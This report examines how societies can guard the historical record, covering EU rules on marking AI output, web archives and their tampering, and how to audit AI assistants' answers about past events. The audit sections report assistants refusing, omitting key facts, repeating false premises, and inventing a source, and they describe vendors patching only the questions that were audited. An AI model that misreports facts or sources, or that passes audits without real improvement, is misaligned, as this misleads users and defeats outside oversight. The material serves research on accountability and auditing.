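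A voluntary code explains how AI companies can mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) also describes a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest clearly enough for people to notice. The code generally asks AI companies for both signed metadata, the approach C2PA takes, and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. In a picture, the watermark can consist of tiny changes to the pixels. Signatories must generally also offer free detection tools and, by February 2027, have a way for these to work across different companies' watermarks.

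Marks on text are much weaker. Plain text copied from a chat cannot carry signed metadata. A company can instead make its model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that a detector recognises, but rewording the text can remove the pattern. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that in August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text.

The exceptions also matter for accounts of the past. AI summaries need a machine-readable mark but AI translations do not, so a translation that turned "chained" into "jammed" would carry no sign that a machine had produced it. Publishers don't have to label AI-written text visibly if they take genuine editorial responsibility for it. Pictures, sound and video made before August 2026 need no marks.

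These rules could help newspapers and websites filter out a flood of fakes, such as hundreds of AI-made pictures of the ferry being bombed, if whoever spreads them doesn't bother to remove the marks. But the marks show only whether a machine made something, not whether it is accurate. Even a correct summary of the coroner's report gets a mark if an assistant wrote it. If people learn to associate marks with fakes, they may even put more trust in an official's handwritten lie about the storm because it has no mark.

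### Weak points in the archives

Everything Lawfare recovered came from one organisation, the Internet Archive. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Archive had saved more than 900 billion pages by January 2025, but that a few months earlier hackers had stolen the login details of 31 million users and defaced its home page. Lawsuits are another danger. Book publishers sued the Archive over its lending of scanned books and won on appeal in 2024, and record companies sued over its digitised old recordings and settled in 2025. Neither case was about the Wayback Machine, but a large enough loss in any case could threaten everything the organisation runs.

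Many newspapers now block the Wayback Machine because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive without paying. In April 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) cited a count of 241 sites, including those of 23 news organisations. By May, more than 340 local news outlets in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab count covered in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

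The evidence for this fear is mixed. The Internet Archive quotes a Nieman Lab reporter who said no publisher had been able to name an AI company that had done it. However, Kirchner and colleagues found that archiving a page can attract AI crawlers to the original website. They saved 195 of their own test pages with Perma.cc, an archive that publishes a list of new addresses. Within a week, the pages received more than 2,700 requests from outsiders, mostly from two crawlers, one of which collects training text for the Chinese company ByteDance.

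Whatever the reason, the blocking does the most damage to the record of events like the Almery sinking. Hundreds of organisations may save a presidential speech, but the local paper may have the only detailed report on a shipwreck. If the paper blocks archives and later closes, that report could disappear even if no government tried to suppress it.

More archives would help, but only to a limited extent. If each of three archives independently saved 15 percent of vanished pages, together they would have 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. The actual share would probably be lower, because the archives would tend to save the same well-known pages, and a publisher that blocks one would probably block all three.

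Archived pages can also change. For *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed how a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page looked to everyone who opened it in the Wayback Machine, without touching the Internet Archive's stored files. The page relied on material from another website whose address had since become available, so they bought the address and supplied new material. They switched the demonstration off once it had worked. In most cases, only the owner of an address that a page relies on can do this. The Internet Archive responded by blocking many such changes and showing users when it had saved each part of a page.

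Kirchner and colleagues tested eight archives and found that website owners could manipulate how each one displayed their own pages. Sometimes the owner could give the archive a different page from the one ordinary visitors saw. In seven of the eight, the owner could also change a page the archive had already saved. A ministry could in principle use this to make its old statements match its new ones, but not to rewrite a newspaper's pages.

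Archive.today, whose operator is anonymous, was the only archive that resisted later changes by website owners. But in January 2026, a few months after the study came out, the site began using its visitors' browsers to overload a small blog, according to Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. In February, Wikipedia editors found that someone running the archive had altered saved pages, putting the blog owner's name in place of an alias the operator had used. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reports that the altered pages were copies of a post the blogger had cited in writing about the attack.

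English Wikipedia's editors decided to remove almost 700,000 links to archive.today because the site's operator had tampered with archived content, even though some of the linked pages survived nowhere else. As one editor objected, the tampering had come to light in only a single, unusual feud. But it showed that the operator was able and willing to alter a copy, and readers had no general way to tell which other copies were sound. If somebody had published hashes when the pages were saved, editors could have kept every page that still matched.

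Nelson and Weigle, computer scientists who study web archives, warn that people implicitly trust archived pages, even though these pages now serve as evidence about the present as well as curiosities from the past. The safest habit is to compare copies from archives that have different owners. Libraries have automated this with a system called LOCKSS (DSHR's Blog, 2017). Many libraries keep the same material, and their computers regularly compare copies and repair any that differ. If a word is "chained" in six libraries' copies and "jammed" in a seventh's, the seventh library replaces its copy. To falsify the record, a government would have to alter most of the copies at about the same time, which is difficult if the libraries are in different countries.

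### Which safeguard stops which revision

The table ranks the safeguards by how much revision each could prevent on its own. The order is a judgment, since nobody has tested them against one another.

| Safeguard | What it stops best | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies in many independent libraries, some of them abroad | Suppression by deletion, and secret changes to a record | Events that nobody recorded |
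| 2. Evidence from several origins, as in NPR's archive | Replacement, because readers can check the new story against footage and court results | People who distrust whoever collected it |
| 3. A single web archive | Deletion of pages it has already saved | Blocked or overlooked pages, and a dishonest operator |
| 4. Published hashes and timestamps | Altered documents and backdated forgeries | Deletion, and documents that were false from the start |
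| 5. Content credentials | Fake pictures passed off as the work of a known camera or newspaper | Files whose credentials are missing |
| 6. Marks on AI output | Careless flooding with AI-made pictures | Reworded text, and anything people wrote themselves |

Independent copies rank first because the other safeguards are of little use without a surviving file. Hashes rank fourth only because they can't preserve anything themselves. Combined with copies, they may offer the most protection for the effort, since a library can compute one in a second and a single hash printed in a newspaper can help people detect changes to a million documents.

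All six protect the surviving record, which is only one of the four layers of a society's memory. Archives around the world hold photographs of the 1989 killings in Beijing, but this has done little for students who never look for them. An archive can bring an account back into circulation only if teachers, journalists or AI assistants use it.

None of the six measures prevents people from reinterpreting the record. Even if Almery's library saved the coroner's report, sent copies to three other countries and published the hash in every newspaper, a minister could still read the report word for word in parliament and praise the owner for chaining the exits.

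## What can be checked in the assistants themselves?

An accurate account on the open web does not guarantee an accurate answer from an assistant. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it wrote about them. Similarly, every assistant could go on blaming the storm at Almery even if six libraries held identical copies of the coroner's report.

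When AI assistants get recent news wrong, the cause is often a failed search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The best four got more than 90 percent right. In over 70 percent of the errors, the chatbot had found the wrong page or nothing relevant. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

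### A repeatable audit

Outsiders can check whether assistants find the record, and what they do with it, by asking the same questions at regular intervals:

1. Choose documented events and, before asking anything, list from primary records what a full answer should contain.
2. Write each question in a neutral form and in a form with a false premise, such as "Why did the storm sink the ferry?", and have native speakers translate both.
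3. On fixed dates, ask every provider's assistant each question many times from new accounts, with web search on and, where possible, off.
4. Save the complete answers with their links, the date and the name of the model.
5. Give the answers to scorers who don't know which company or month they came from.

The audit should include questions with false premises, because people who learned the storm story at school will ask about the storm. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, models correctly answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions but only 19 to 70 percent of questions that contained a subtle falsehood.

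Researchers and journalists already carry out parts of this procedure. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. The test was limited to a single round of questions, all in English.

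*Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes an Internet Archive project that sends questions to many chatbots around the world on a schedule and stores the answers in the Wayback Machine. By November 2025, staff were writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news, according to Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content, Including Google's AI Overviews*. If somebody asks the same questions in 2036, comparing the two sets of answers will show how assistants' accounts of 2025 have changed. Nobody seems to be running all five steps yet for events of the last few decades.

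### One question, four kinds of failure

Suppose the auditor asks, "Why did so many people die when the ferry sank off Almery in 2009?" The checklist, taken from the coroner's file, has three items: 212 people drowned, chains held the emergency exits shut, and the owner had put the chains there.

| Answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this subject." | Refusal | It gives no account at all |
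| "The ferry sank on a windy night and 212 people drowned." | Omission | Everything in it is true, but the chains and the owner are missing |
| "The storm jammed the exits, and 212 people drowned." | False statement | It contradicts the coroner's file |
| "The owner, who was bravely fighting smugglers, had chained the exits, and 212 people sadly drowned." | Slanted framing | All three items are there, but the wording excuses the owner |

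The checklist is enough to identify the first three failures. To detect a slant, the auditor can show readers one answer from March and one from September, without dates, and ask which is more favorable to the owner. If the framing hasn't changed, readers should pick each month's answer about half the time. Waight and colleagues used a similar comparison to find differences between languages.

Some answers fit more than one category. NPR's auditors asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI's answer attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a story, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful debunking.

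A single accuracy score would hide important changes. The Decoder reports that the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's regular test refused 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while false answers rose from 18 to 35 percent. By subtraction, correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with a false answer.

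Omissions may be the most common problem. Ortu and colleagues graded the answers that were not clearly closer to the mainstream account, and no more than about 4 percent fully endorsed the revisionist one. For most models, the largest group of these answers softened or left out the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". But the three grading models gave the same grade only 59 percent of the time, though they agreed 78 percent of the time on the simpler question of which account an answer was closer to. An audit should therefore report omissions and slant with more caution than refusals.

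Since answers vary, the auditor also has to ask often enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If a share p₁ of answers mention the chains in March and p₂ in September, with n answers in each month, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than two standard errors. With 200 answers a month, a fall from 80 to 60 percent is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. With 20 answers a month, the same fall is less than one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. But putting 100 questions to five assistants in six languages, 200 times each, would take 600,000 answers per round. A smaller audit would start with 20 answers to each question and collect more only where something seemed to have changed.

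The pattern of changes can then suggest a cause. If every company's assistant stops mentioning the chains, but only when search is on, the web pages have probably changed. If one company's answers change on all subjects at once, it has probably released a new model. If only its answers about the ferry change, somebody may have added an instruction or a filter on that subject.

### What an audit misses

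An auditor who uses new accounts doesn't see what an assistant tells people whose preferences it has stored. Volunteers could share their own chats, but they wouldn't be typical users.

European law may make assistants a little easier to check. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unclear how far this covers chats in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Researchers might therefore get data on answers about last week's crane collapse but not on answers about the ferry, which the model can give from its training alone.

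Companies can also fix the answers to questions they know about without improving the others. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its search summaries had failed, Microsoft's search no longer produced summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. An auditor can guard against this by keeping half the questions secret and replacing any that become public. Publishing a hash of the secret list beforehand would later help show that the questions weren't picked to embarrass a particular company.

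The list also covers only events that somebody thought to include. An audit of 100 famous massacres and elections would not detect a change in how assistants tell the story of the Almery ferry.

### Links to the evidence

If assistants cited the coroner's report, readers could check the answer themselves. Many answers already include links, but the linked pages don't always support them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) divided Google's search summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found that 11 percent lacked support. The pages contradicted about 4 percent of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7 percent. Summaries that cited more reliable websites were not much more faithful to their sources.

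*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives a much worse figure for Google's medical summaries. Of 12,175 statements whose citations could be checked, the cited text supported only 47.1 percent. The two studies used different searches and different software to judge support, so the difference in subject may not explain the whole gap.

*Sources of Truth* (2026) covers 1,140 answers about mental health from three products. Overall, 7.3 percent of the answers cited nothing, as did 14.5 percent of ChatGPT's. English answers averaged about 18 citations and answers in other languages about nine, though a few ChatGPT answers with very long lists inflate the English average.

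An answer with perfect citations can still omit facts. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations that support their statements. Suppose an answer cites the coroner's report for the 212 deaths and a weather record for the strong wind. Both citations support their statements, so its citation accuracy is 100 percent, even though it never mentions the chains.

Few people open the links in AI answers. In browsing data that 900 American adults shared for March 2025, Pew Research Center found that users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. In a usability study covered in Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, 19 percent of people searching on phones and 7.4 percent of those on computers clicked a citation. In a British survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most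 users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), one in four ChatGPT users said they click through. Pew's figure is a share of visits, while the others are shares of people, and someone who opens a link in only one of fifty searches can still count as a person who clicks.

Links are still worth having, because 1 percent of a million visits is 10,000, and one of those readers may be a journalist. A requirement to link to the original document would have exposed the claim about *Le Point*, since there was no article to link to. Links to documents that a government might delete, such as the January 6 news releases, should go to archived copies. No major provider seems to have promised to cite primary records first or to link to archived copies.

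### What companies can publish and keep

The fastest way to change an assistant's answers is to edit its system prompt, and publishing the prompt would expose those edits. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the "white genocide" answers. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims in the published prompt. A dated log of every change would also have shown when the unauthorised instruction was added in May, provided the log matched the prompt in use. But outsiders can't confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, and publishing it doesn't reveal changes made through post-training or a separate filter.

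OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the spec, they should rely on "evidence-based information from reliable sources", according to NPR. Auditors can hold the company to that standard, but they can't learn from the spec what instructions ChatGPT received on a given day.

Disclosing training sources would help researchers check for slower changes. Waight and colleagues could count Chinese state text in a public collection, but not in the text used to train commercial models. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A list of websites would reveal only part of the problem, since most copies of state text are on sites the state doesn't run. Researchers need to search the text itself, which only the developers of a few fully open models allow.

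Researchers can put new questions to an old model if they still have access to it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and gives research on past models as one reason. Keeping the weights doesn't give outsiders access to them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. The company says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it hasn't committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi objects that the promise ends with the company and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

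Waight and colleagues tested commercial models that have since gone out of service. With preserved copies, historians could repeat those tests and add questions about events that nobody had thought to include. Preserved models would have been little help with Grok in May 2025, because the change was in the system prompt, not the weights. An old model also cannot reproduce an answer that depended on that day's search results. Saved answers can show what an assistant said in such cases, but only for questions somebody asked at the time.

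### Who decides what the right answer is?

These checks could give governments a new way to control how the past is remembered. If a law required assistants to answer correctly about history, someone would have to decide what was correct, and every assistant would have to give that official version. A Soviet regulator in 1985 would have marked the true account of Katyn as false. China already requires models to uphold "core socialist values".

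Neutrality standards, such as the one in the American order on government purchases, carry a similar risk, because the officials who apply them may favour one account. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which are less partisan, have called for stronger enforcement of "information integrity laws", according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Even if they only want assistants to quote news accurately, a later government could apply these laws more broadly.

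The best reply is that disclosure and comparison don't require anyone to decide what is true. An auditor can report that 80 percent of a company's answers mentioned the chains in March and 60 percent in September, and publish the answers next to the coroner's report. The minister who admires the ferry's owner can check the same figures and argue that the chains deserve less attention. A law can likewise require companies to publish their models' instructions, or to let outsiders test the models, without regulating what the answers say.

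This reply works better for changes than for errors that were there from the start. If every assistant has always blamed the storm, in every language, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, and someone has to point out that the coroner's report contradicts them all. Auditors also have to judge which events and records to use. Ortu and colleagues, who worked without professional historians, expect their selection to be biased, and have released all 500 pairs of accounts so that others can dispute them. Auditors with opposing politics could score the same saved answers against their own checklists, and readers could see where the scores differed and which documents each side had relied on.
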